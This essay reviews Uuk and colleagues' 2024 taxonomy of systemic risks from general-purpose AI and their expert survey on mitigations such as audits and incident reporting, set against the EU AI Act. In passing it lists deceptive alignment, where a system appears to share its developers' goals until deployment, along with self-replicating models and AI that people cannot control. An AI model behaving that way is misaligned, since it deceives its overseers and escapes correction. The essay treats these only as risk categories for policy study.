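# The Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI by Risto Uuk and Colleagues

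## What the EU AI Act means by systemic risk, and why researchers set out to list such risks

In November 2024, two groups of researchers finished papers on the large-scale harms that general-purpose AI could cause. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews the academic literature and sorts these harms into 13 categories. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on which safeguards would reduce them. Both groups wrote with the European Union's AI Act of 2024 in mind and took the term "systemic risk" from it.

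Risto Uuk led both papers and is the only person on both author lists. He works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, and is a doctoral researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium. His co-authors on the taxonomy, dated 22 November, were Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, an independent researcher; Daniel Guppy of the University of Otago; Lode Lauwaert of KU Leuven; Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Google Research and the Alan Turing Institute; Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative; Peter Slattery of MIT FutureTech; and Carina Prunkl of Utrecht University. His co-authors on the survey, dated 14 November, were Annemieke Brouwer and Tim Schreier of the Future of Life Institute, Noemi Dreksler of the Centre for the Governance of AI, Valeria Pulignano of KU Leuven and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University. Bommasani was also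 involved in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, but according to a footnote in the survey, work on it began before he took that role and is unconnected to it.

The Future of Life Institute has a stake in the subject. Uuk is its Head of EU Policy and Research, and according to Nexa's *Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, the notice of a talk he gave, he contributed to the process that brought general-purpose AI and systemic risk into the Act. He still writes the institute's newsletter on the law, as in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), and the institute comments on enforcement rules, as in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*. The taxonomy also cites the institute's 2021 position paper on the Act. The lead author therefore helped create the legal category that the two papers try to fill in, though none of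 these ties by itself counts against the findings.

### The definition and its conditions

The AI Act began in 2021 as a proposal to regulate uses of AI, with stricter rules for riskier uses. The Council and the European Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose models. As European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains, the final law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A system is a finished product, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The concept of systemic risk applies to models, which are the underlying AI that such products run on.

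In the European Commission's online text of *Article 3*, point 65 defines systemic risk by several conditions that must all be met. One is that the risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Point 64 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown. The threshold therefore rises as models improve, and a capability that counted as high-impact one year may no longer count two years later, even if it is just as dangerous.

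The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach, which is roughly how widely people and firms use them. It can also come from harm to people's health or safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. These effects may be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so a regulator does not have to wait until the harm has happened.

Finally, the risk must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from a model's developer through the companies that build on the model to the people who use their products. Maham and Küspert (2023), in *Governing General Purpose AI*, describe the worry behind this condition, which is that a shortcoming in one model could reappear in thousands of systems built on it.

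Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act, which Uuk and colleagues quote in the taxonomy, defines "risk" as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. In ordinary use the word is looser and can mean an unwanted event, its cause or simply its probability, and much writing about AI switches between these meanings. The taxonomy lists causes as "sources of risk", separately from the harms themselves.

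The Act's examples of systemic risk are in Recital 110 of its preamble, which lists major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The list also includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, such as lower barriers to developing weapons, as well as offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves, harmful bias, disinformation, and a single event that sets off a chain reaction across a city or a whole field of activity. The list is explicitly open-ended. The recital also mentions factors that make these risks worse, including a model's autonomy, its access to tools, how its developer releases it and how easily a user can remove its guardrails.

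Uuk and colleagues divided the recital's contents into 14 harms and 16 sources of harm before they began sorting the literature. Some of the divisions were judgement calls. For example, the recital refers to "risks from models of making copies of themselves", whereas the taxonomy classifies self-replication as a source of risk, something that could lead to harm without being a harm itself.

### The compute threshold

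The Act uses a threshold for training computation to decide which companies have to deal with systemic risks. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company above the threshold may contest the presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that the model poses no systemic risk.

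The threshold still stands, although many people have called it outdated. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. That November, Euronews (2025) quoted the same complaint from CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, after the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act, left the threshold unchanged. The Omnibus became law in July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), and the Act's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 keeps the threshold at 10^25.

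The Commission could change the threshold through a delegated act, without new legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, while work on the criteria for systemic risk had become less of a priority. By April the Commission had still not committed to an update, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months. The difficulty arises because Article 3 defines the relevant capabilities relative to the most advanced models of the day, while Article 51 sets a fixed amount of computation. As large training runs become common, the presumption in Article 51 will cover more and more models that are far behind the most advanced ones.

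### Neighbouring ideas

In finance, systemic risk usually means that an entire financial system could collapse because its parts depend on one another, as when one bank's failure causes its creditors to fail. The Act's term mostly describes the size and spread of a harm rather than its mechanism, so a harm can be systemic without any chain of failures, although the recital's example of a chain reaction comes close to the financial meaning. Uuk and colleagues note the difference and use the Act's meaning because they think the first comprehensive AI law is likely to set precedents elsewhere.

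Other writers on AI had used "systemic" more narrowly. Maham and Küspert sorted nine risks of general-purpose AI into unreliability, misuse and systemic risks. They counted as systemic only the risks that follow from centralised development and rapid adoption, such as concentrated economic power or a society that cannot adapt in time. They put biological weapons under misuse and discrimination under unreliability. The Act's recital calls all of these risks systemic, so someone who reads both the law and the literature can easily mistake a difference in terminology for a disagreement about the risks.

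The idea of societal harm is closer to the Act's concern with "society as a whole". In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) treats harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and distinguishes types of harm by whose interest is set back. When a biased facial recognition system leads to discrimination against a person of colour, that person suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of the harms to everyone in the same position. People whom the system never scans also have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. A setback to that interest is societal harm, which goes beyond the sum of the individual harms.

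Smuha wanted to solve a practical problem in EU law, which relies heavily on individuals to bring complaints even though they often have little reason or ability to do so. They may not know that an AI system has harmed them, or be able to prove it. The loss to each may be too small to justify a legal challenge. They may even have consented, as when users hand over data that someone later uses to manipulate other voters. Environmental law faces similar problems, so Smuha borrowed remedies from it, such as mandatory impact assessments and public monitoring. The taxonomy cites this work, but societal harm and systemic risk are different tests. Societal harm depends on whose interest suffers, while systemic risk depends on how far a harm can spread and which capabilities it comes from.

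*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), by one of the taxonomy's co-authors, describes two ways AI could end humanity or permanently cripple its prospects, which differ in how quickly they unfold. On the *decisive* hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by an AI far more intelligent than people. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where individually minor emissions may add up to irreversible change.

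The argument rests on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A small disturbance spreads through a network, other failures amplify it, and past some critical threshold the whole system changes state. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Manipulation has ruined public debate, attackers use insecure household devices to target power grids, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to handle. The scenario shows that such a path is coherent, but not that it is likely. Kasirzadeh does not say where the critical thresholds lie, so it is hard to tell how close a society is to one.

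The accumulative view influenced the taxonomy. Uuk and colleagues conclude that systemic risks are usually cumulative and resemble climate change more than sudden events. The Act does not specify how quickly a systemic risk must develop.

### Three cases

The first example is a model that helps someone build a pathogen. Recital 110 comes close to naming this case, and the effects on public health and security are plain. The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities if the most advanced models give help that weaker models and textbooks do not. The condition about the value chain is harder to apply. One person using one model might be enough to cause the harm, and the pathogen would then spread from person to person with no software company involved. The condition fits if it refers to the spread of the dangerous capability, which every product built on the model may pass on. Article 3 also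 produces an odd result, because the model no longer has high-impact capabilities once newer models have overtaken it, even though it can give the same help as before.

A slow loss of trust in news is hard to fit to the definition for other reasons. It can meet the requirement of scale, because thousands of products can produce false articles and images, and the recital mentions disinformation that threatens democratic values. But cheap and outdated models can produce them too, so it is doubtful that the risk is specific to the most advanced ones. Someone defending the classification would have to show that better models persuade more people, or deceive them in ways that older ones cannot. Causation is also a problem. In the taxonomy, Uuk and colleagues cite a 2021 submission to the Commission by Clarke and colleagues, which argues that fake content can lower trust in general without directly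 harming any one person. This is a clear example of what Smuha calls societal harm, and it is hard to reconcile with a definition of risk as the probability that harm occurs, since a gradual decline doesn't occur at any obvious moment.

Bias in one company's hiring tool is the weakest candidate for a systemic risk, even though the recital lists harmful bias "with risks to individuals, communities or societies". A simple statistical program can discriminate, so the bias fails the first condition unless it somehow stems from advanced capabilities. One employer's tool is also very unlikely to have a significant impact on the EU market, and it has no value chain to spread through. The Act instead covers the tool under its rules for AI systems. The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that Uuk created, shows employment among the high-risk uses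 in Annex III, for which the rules apply from December 2027. The case for systemic risk is stronger if hundreds of employers buy tools built on the same general-purpose model, because the same applicants might then meet the same bias wherever they apply. That would satisfy the condition about spread and perhaps the one about impact, but the first condition would remain doubtful.

In Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting "Systemic Risks" into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, Theodoros Karathanasis, a research fellow at the Chair in Grenoble, argues that the terms "high-impact" and "significant impact" are unclear and partly redundant, and cause confusion about where a risk comes from and how far it must affect the EU's internal market. Karathanasis asks whether companies will exploit this confusion, for instance by accepting that a risk is significant while denying that it is systemic.

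The cases support much of the objection, mainly because of the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities", which a company could rely on in every case except the pathogen one. The grammar of Article 3(65) also leaves unclear whether damage to health or rights is enough by itself or counts only through its impact on the market. Uuk and colleagues treat the damage as enough. They quote the full definition but then use "systemic risk" to mean large-scale societal risks in general, leaving out both the market and the link to advanced capabilities. This broader meaning suits a survey of the literature, but it allows a harm to appear in the taxonomy without meeting the legal test.

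### The gap the researchers saw

The law left the details to later guidance. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, was to have codes of practice ready by May 2025, and Uuk and colleagues say that the Act also envisaged a taxonomy of systemic risks. They hoped to supply material for both. They found many proposed safeguards but little systematic assessment of whether any would work. The one earlier study of expert consensus, by Schuett and colleagues in 2023, had asked about artificial general intelligence broadly and collected only numerical answers, which could not show the experts' reasoning.

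Several lists of AI risks already existed. Uuk and colleagues judged the taxonomy by Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) too narrow and Aguirre's (2023) unsystematic. Smuha had given examples of risks, and Acemoglu (2021) had discussed the harms of certain risks. Weidinger and colleagues (2021) had covered ethical and social risks of every size, mixing large-scale harms with small ones. Critch and Russell (2023) had aimed for an exhaustive taxonomy but organized it by who is accountable, which is of limited use to an official who wants to know what kinds of harm to look for.

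Uuk and colleagues consulted Maham and Küspert's map when they chose their search terms, but they do not include it in that list of predecessors. The map covered general-purpose AI and was written for European policymakers, and Maham and Küspert called it comprehensive. However, they worked from observed examples and scenarios, while Uuk and colleagues base their claim to be first on their use of a systematic review.

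## The taxonomy: thirteen kinds of risk and fifty sources

Uuk and colleagues did a systematic review, which follows a written protocol so that readers can check how the reviewers found and chose their documents. They asked how academic writers characterise systemic risks from AI. They accepted papers, books, reports and dissertations in English and left out blogs, newspapers and other non-academic material. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, which cover research of all kinds, and the legal database MyHein.

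In May 2024, Uuk and colleagues tested two search strategies. The first looked for documents on AI that contained words such as "systemic" and "risk", not necessarily side by side. The second required fixed phrases such as "systemic risk", "existential risk" or "societal impact". Three reviewers independently screened the titles of up to 200 results per database. They judged 13.4% of the first strategy's results relevant and 24.8% of the second's, so the team used the second.

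The search produced 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three reviewers screened every title and abstract, settled their disagreements by discussion and kept 112. After a closer check, they excluded 26 of those, mostly for not discussing risks, which left 86.

The next step, which Uuk and colleagues call a "rapid review", was much quicker. They noted the risks and sources discussed in each of the 86 documents and drew up their lists, using the AI Act's definitions and examples as a guide. The usual method, coding, is slower and involves breaking a text into passages and grouping these into categories. Uuk and colleagues had started coding the documents but left this for the next version of the paper.

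The search phrases affected what the reviewers found. About a fifth of the 86 titles refer to existential or catastrophic risk, and one paper is about the danger of finding alien AI during the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. At least four concern finance, where "systemic risk" has the older meaning that the authors had set aside. But a study of biased hiring software would turn up only if it used a phrase such as "societal impact".

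### The thirteen categories

Uuk and colleagues list the categories alphabetically and do not rank them.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Control | AI that acts against human interests, including AI that people can no longer control |
| Democracy | Damage to democratic processes and to trust in institutions |
| Discrimination | Inequality and bias on a large scale |
| Economy | Job losses, wealth inequality, financial instability, exploitation of workers |
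| Environment | Climate change and pollution |
| Fundamental rights | Large-scale violation of human rights and freedoms |
| Governance | Failures of regulation and oversight, because AI is complex and changes fast |
| Harms to non-humans | Harm to animals, and the development of AI that can suffer |
| Information | Large-scale influence on communication and on how people form beliefs |
| Irreversible change | Lasting damage to social structures, norms and relationships |
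| Power | Concentration of military, economic or political power in those who control AI |
| Security | Cyber warfare, arms races and geopolitical instability |
| Warfare | AI that worsens the effects or failures of CBRN weapons |

Suppose a government uses AI to track its citizens' movements and read their messages. This falls under Fundamental rights because it violates their privacy, under Power because it strengthens whoever is in office, and under Democracy because it discourages people from organising against the government. The overlap does little harm if an official uses the table as a checklist, since the official is just reminded of the same danger three times. But a researcher counting incidents in each category would have to count the surveillance three times or choose one category, and Uuk and colleagues give no rule for choosing.

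Uuk and colleagues planned to refine the categories over several rounds, using Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann's (2013) method for developing taxonomies. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) compares existing taxonomies of AI risk against common criteria for a good classification. The categories should not overlap or be too numerous, and together they should cover the whole field. A taxonomy should also have a procedure for revision and help to explain the things it sorts. Slattery and colleagues found that many taxonomies meet some of these criteria at the expense of others.

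The thirteen categories are manageable in number and cover a lot, including the suffering of AI systems, which few other lists mention. However, the taxonomy has no obvious place for the failure of a power grid or a hospital network, although the Act's recital mentions disruptions of critical sectors. The categories also overlap, which is a common weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has only three categories and still warns that they are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) calls the way researchers categorise such risks "fairly subjective". It may not be possible to do much better, and *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), which presents a taxonomy for a narrower subject, leaves open how much more coherent such a scheme could become.

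Another reason to doubt governance as a category is that failed oversight looks more like a cause than a harm. When it fails, people suffer through some other harm, such as an unsafe product or unlawful surveillance. The paper's list of sources includes "rapid development outpacing regulation", which is nearly the same idea. The description of the category is mostly about how hard AI is to govern, though a state that can no longer enforce its laws could reasonably be said to have lost something valuable in itself. Slattery and colleagues faced the same problem. They discarded entries such as "governance - regulation" where the original authors had not explained how this was a risk, yet they kept "governance failure" as a category of their own.

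Almost any harm can be irreversible. The extinction of a species is irreversible, and a dictatorship that controls powerful AI might be too. Under the Act's definition of risk, irreversibility would presumably count towards a harm's severity. The "irreversible change" category does cover something distinct, damage to norms and relationships, so a name such as "social and cultural change" would remove most of the confusion.

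### The fifty sources

The 50 sources of risk are also listed alphabetically, although Uuk and colleagues say they are of many kinds. Many are things AI can do, such as making pathogens more lethal, persuading people, automating jobs, monitoring citizens or trading so fast that markets become more volatile. Others are defects, such as biased training data or *deceptive alignment*, in which a system appears to share its developers' goals during development but becomes dangerous once they deploy it.

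Some sources of risk involve users, who may trust AI output without checking it (automation bias) or rely on AI too heavily in finance and healthcare. Others involve market incentives. Competing companies may neglect safety or outsource the labelling of training data to low-income countries in ways that perpetuate inequality. If a few models dominate the market, their failures can affect many people at once. Weak governance also contributes, for example when technology develops faster than the law. Several other sources involve the difficulty of noticing harm, proving it or working out who is responsible.

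Some of the entries could be merged, such as "ability to persuade" and "widespread use of persuasion tools". Others have misleading names. For example, "limitations in model generative accuracy" is about convincing deepfakes. A bigger problem is that the taxonomy does not link the sources to the 13 categories, so it explains little about how a given harm comes about. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), another catalogue from the same period, covers methods for managing risks as well as their sources, and looks at each stage from development to deployment. It is probably more useful to an engineer deciding where to intervene.

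The source called "complexity-induced knowledge gap" comes from Smuha's 2021 article on societal harm, which the taxonomy's appendix quotes. Smuha says that such harm is hard to demonstrate and to connect to its cause, and calls this the "knowledge gap problem". She saw it as an obstacle to legal complaints, but the taxonomy treats it as a cause of systemic risk. It is at best an indirect cause, in that a company may continue a harmful practice because nobody can prove the damage.

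Of the appendix's 38 quotations about sources of risk, 15 come from Smuha's article and nine from a 2024 paper by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini on arguments for catastrophic risk. The taxonomy's abstract highlights three key sources: knowledge gaps, challenges in recognising harm, and the unpredictable course of AI development. The first two closely match Smuha's concerns. Uuk and colleagues do not report how many documents mention each source, so it is unclear why these three are key. They say the quotations are only a selection, so they may have had more evidence than they printed.

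### Gradual or sudden harm

The paper's most striking claim is that systemic risks are usually cumulative. This is a claim about frequency, but the review contains no count that could support it. Uuk and colleagues also say repeatedly that they do not judge how plausible any of the risks are. A review of that kind could show at most that scholars usually *describe* the harms as gradual, since sudden harms might be more likely even if scholars describe them less often.

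The taxonomy covers both gradual and sudden harms. Discrimination, environmental damage and loss of trust in institutions tend to build up over time, but a biological attack does not, and a loss of control over AI might not either. Several of the sources of risk could also cause harm quickly. AI systems may make errors too fast for people to correct, a failure may cascade through connected networks, and a platform that everyone uses may become a single point of failure. The appendix includes a quotation about a "sudden discontinuity" in which AI systems rapidly become far more numerous or intelligent.

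Smuha's article is a likely origin for this idea as well. In the quotations, Smuha contrasts societal harm with an oil leak or a burning forest and says that such harm often comes from the "widespread, repetitive or accumulative character" of a practice. A quotation from a paper by Shelby and colleagues uses the same words with a citation, so it is probably repeating Smuha and does not count as independent support. Smuha was writing about societal harm, not systemic risk.

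In a paper on existential risk, Kasirzadeh distinguished gradual from abrupt paths and treated neither as the normal case. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the same distinction to divide systemic risks into decisive risks and accumulative risks, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

It is easier to defend the weaker claim that *many* of the harms in this literature would build up slowly, and that people who only look for incidents would miss them. This is enough to justify Uuk and colleagues' call for better ways to measure effects on society as a whole. They also write that providers should bear responsibility for potential costs to society. That may be right, but it is a value judgement and does not follow from a review they call purely descriptive.

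### How much the review can support

Uuk and colleagues acknowledge many of the limits of their work. They searched few databases, chose their keywords after a brief, unstructured reading of the literature, and included many documents that had not been peer reviewed. They say that screening involved subjective judgements and that a fuller analysis might reveal more risks and sources. They present the taxonomy as a first version.

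Uuk and colleagues do not say how many documents support each category, and they do not list this as a limitation. Control could rest on forty papers and Harms to non-humans on one. The appendix doesn't show this either, because its quotations about types of risk fall into two blocks, one about control and one about democracy. Some mention jobs or inequality in passing, but the other 11 categories have no quotations of their own. One sentence appears in both blocks because it mentions both subjects. Two quotations come from a work that is missing from the list of included documents. The paper also says that the appendices describe a "random document selection process", but they do not. These problems look like signs of an unfinished draft, and they make the categories hard to check.

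The documents are also older and broader than the taxonomy's title suggests. Of the 86, 52 date from before 2023, before or just as ChatGPT brought general-purpose AI to a wide public. No title contains the words "general-purpose", and only five titles mention ChatGPT, large language models, generative AI or foundation models. The authors acknowledge this breadth in their research question, which covers AI in general, but a 2019 paper about AI in finance can hardly show that a harm is specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

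The promised second version does not seem to have appeared. In the notice for Uuk's later talk, Nexa still describes the taxonomy as "early findings", with the same 13 categories and 50 sources. Researchers have continued to use the original. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (July 2026) includes it in a table of risk taxonomies.

### The AI Risk Repository

The AI Risk Repository, a public database run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the closest thing the taxonomy has to a successor. Peter Slattery, who leads it, co-wrote the taxonomy, and Uuk co-wrote the repository's 2026 paper. Slattery and colleagues collected existing lists of risks instead of searching the literature for individual risks. They found 17,288 records and screened 7,945 of them, using machine learning to decide when further screening was unlikely to be worthwhile.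 The screening and later suggestions from experts gave them 74 frameworks containing 1,725 risks.

They then sorted the risks using two schemes. The first records whether a human or an AI causes the risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The second has seven domains with 24 subdomains, such as fraud, loss of privacy and environmental harm. The taxonomy's two lists similarly separate causes from harms, but these researchers applied both schemes to the same risks. They attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to human decisions. The average framework covered only eight of the 24 subdomains, and just 3% of the frameworks mentioned the welfare of AI systems.

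The repository is also easier to keep up to date. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the fourth version added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories. But Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way, and the domains overlap. The database does not record how likely or severe the risks are.

### How likely experts think the risks are

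To fill that gap, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess the repository's 24 risks (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. The experts rated only risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

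For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would take no further measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones. The highest level, catastrophic, included harms such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or a global collapse of democracy.

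Without further measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Their average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for the centralisation of power, 16.6% for competitive dynamics and 12.8% for false information. With practical measures, none of the 24 fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm at 12%, and the centralisation of power, and inequality and unemployment, at 11%.

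These figures may well be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves, and earlier research has found that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues say their results are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms, but that could mean a forecast of 2% where the experts said 20%. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, although these were for much worse catastrophes, such as 800 million deaths.

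Adding the figures together would also be a mistake, because one catastrophe could fall under several risks. Competitive dynamics, like Governance in the taxonomy, is largely a cause of other harms. A race between companies might lead one of them to release a model with dangerous capabilities, and the experts could have counted the resulting disaster under both competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities.

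The study gives only partial support to the idea that systemic harms are usually gradual. The two risks with the highest chance of catastrophe (dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks) could cause harm very suddenly. But three of the five risks whose chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% despite practical measures would mostly develop slowly: environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. The method may also understate slow-developing risks. Five years is a short time for slow changes to become catastrophic, and Saeri and colleagues note that their severity scale may be easier to apply to security threats than to gradual social and economic change.

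Slow harms may also get less attention from lawmakers. Researchers at the MIT AI Risk Repository used a language model to check a large collection of AI governance documents for the same 24 risks. Power centralisation and environmental harm were among the five risks that the fewest documents covered.

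## The expert survey: which safeguards are thought to work

The second paper is about how companies that develop general-purpose models could reduce such harms. Uuk and colleagues began with 37 candidate measures, tested them with 15 people at a workshop, and included 27 in the final questionnaire. They invited 303 experts to answer it, and 76 (25%) did. The questionnaire covered four risks from Recital 110: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, CBRN dangers and discrimination.

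The experts stated how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would reduce each of four risks, so a full set of answers came to 108 ratings. They also chose the ten measures they thought would make the best combination, and many added comments. Asking for a combination was useful because measures overlap. An expert might rate two kinds of outside inspection highly and still think that one of them is enough.

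The experts were instructed to assume that the law required each measure, that the company carried it out well and that its supervisors were competent. Without this assumption, one expert might have rated audits lower because good auditors are scarce, and another because companies would refuse them access. The ratings would then have mixed opinions of the measure with opinions of the industry. But the assumption also means that the results describe each measure only under favourable conditions.

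### The measures the experts favoured

The experts thought that a broad range of the measures would help. Uuk and colleagues single out eight as priorities, including thresholds that fix in advance how much risk is too much. Three of the eight drew the most agreement: depending on the risk, 70–91% of the experts agreed that incident reporting would reduce it, 70–86% said the same of risk assessments before a model's release, and 62–87% said so of third-party audits before release.

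In incident reporting, a company discloses accidents and near misses involving its models and shares what it knows about security threats. Although this only works after something has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong, it is meant to let other companies fix a weakness before it harms their own users and to alert regulators to problems they would otherwise miss.

In a pre-deployment risk assessment, the company works out what could go wrong if it releases a model, including how people might misuse it. For CBRN risks, this could involve asking biologists to test whether the model gives a novice real help with a pathogen. The company can then add safeguards or decide against the release.

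A third-party audit checks many of the same things, but someone outside the company does it, because a company that has spent heavily on a model has a reason to conclude that it is safe. The auditor needs enough access to test the model independently, or they can only check the company's paperwork.

Experts chose these three measures most often for their best set of ten, and more than 40% included each one. That threshold is only slightly above chance, since someone picking ten of the 27 measures at random would include any given one 37% of the time. The order of the top three is also uncertain. The highest rating for audits was 87% and the highest for risk assessments was 86%, a difference of one person among the 76 respondents.

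### Effectiveness, support and feasibility

The survey measured *perceived* effectiveness, which is how many experts expect a measure to help. Experts can agree that audits would reduce a risk whether they expect a small benefit or a large one, so if 87% of them agree, the reduction would not necessarily be 87%, or even large. To find out how much a measure helps, researchers would have to compare the harm that occurs with and without it, which may never be possible for something as rare as a biological attack.

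Supporting a measure's adoption is also different from thinking it works. An expert might think a measure works but oppose it because it costs too much or gives a regulator too much power, or might support one with doubtful benefits because it is cheap.

In the survey's forerunner, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts whether they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Of the 92 experts they invited, 51 replied, including 25 who worked at companies trying to build AGI. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each statement, and 4.5% of all ratings expressed disagreement. Noemi Dreksler worked on both surveys.

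The three measures that did best in 2024 had also done well in 2023:

| Measure | 2024: share who agreed it would reduce the risk | 2023: average support, from −2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 70–91% | 1.7 |
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 70–86% | 1.9 |
| Third-party model audit | 62–87% | 1.8 |

In 2023, 98% of respondents agreed that companies should commission third-party audits, while in 2024, 62–87% thought audits would reduce a particular risk. The two surveys asked different experts, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The more specific question in 2024 probably also explains part of the gap, because it is easier to agree that companies should do something than to agree that it would protect elections or prevent discrimination. Schuett and colleagues had also asked separately about reporting incidents, which scored 1.7, and sharing security information, which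 scored 1.5. The 2024 survey combined them, so an expert who favoured only one had to give a single answer for both.

The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, had two reviewers assess the 2023 survey. Both valued it, but one objected that its items measure agreement in principle and leave out the trade-offs involved in real governance. The other noted that some of the statements came from the companies' own practices, so employees were partly endorsing what their employers already did. Uuk and colleagues addressed some of these problems by naming specific risks, limiting the best set to ten measures and asking for comments, which the earlier survey had not done. However, they told respondents to assume good execution, so respondents still did not have to weigh many of the hardest trade-offs.

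The survey's evidence on feasibility is much weaker. Uuk and colleagues report that at least 91% of the experts thought the priority measures technically feasible, but this figure counts everyone who did not tick a box saying a measure was *not* feasible. Some of them may have had no opinion or may not have considered the question. In the 2023 survey, which offered "I don't know" as an answer, a quarter of respondents chose it when asked about enterprise risk management, a standard way for a company to manage all its risks together.

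### Who answered

Only six respondents (7.9%) came from industry. This matters most for feasibility, since people who build and release models are the most likely to know whether a measure is practical. The effect on the effectiveness ratings is harder to judge. In a 2023 survey, company employees were more enthusiastic than other respondents, with an average score of 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia, so including more of them here might have raised agreement.

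Another 17.1%, or 13 people, specialised in democratic processes. But all 76 experts rated every risk, so most of the ratings on democracy came from specialists in other fields. The abstract attributes the findings to "domain experts", which is true of the group as a whole, but not every rating came from a specialist in the risk being rated. Looking only at the 13 specialists would not help much, because the margin of error for such a small group is more than 25 percentage points.

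For the whole sample, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who agree and n is the number of respondents. If 66% of 76 people agree, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.66 × 0.34/76), or about 10.7 percentage points, which would put the true figure between roughly 55% and 77%.

Even that is too generous, because the formula assumes that the researchers drew respondents at random from all the relevant experts. Uuk and colleagues chose whom to invite, and three-quarters of those people did not reply. Suppose that 50 of the 76 respondents (66%) agreed with a statement, but that only half of the other 227 people invited would have. Agreement among all 303 would then be 54%. Nobody knows whether the non-respondents were more sceptical, and the formula does not account for that possibility.

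The list of invitees may also be skewed. The Unjournal's reviewers worried that people already committed to AI safety were over-represented in the 2023 survey, and the same worry applies here because three of the six authors work for an institute that campaigns on AI safety. A larger sample chosen in the same way would reduce the margin of error but not any such bias. The survey is good evidence that many informed people expect these measures to help, but it can't be used to estimate what share of all experts do.

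### Slow harms and missing risks

In their comments, experts said that risk assessments, audits and safety drills suit concrete dangers better than effects on democracy. An auditor can check before release whether a model gives useful instructions for making a nerve agent. But no test of a single model can show whether voters will trust the news less after five years of using it and its competitors, because that depends on how millions of people behave and on media and politics that the auditor never examines. Drills have the same limitation because they rehearse responses to emergencies rather than to gradual changes.

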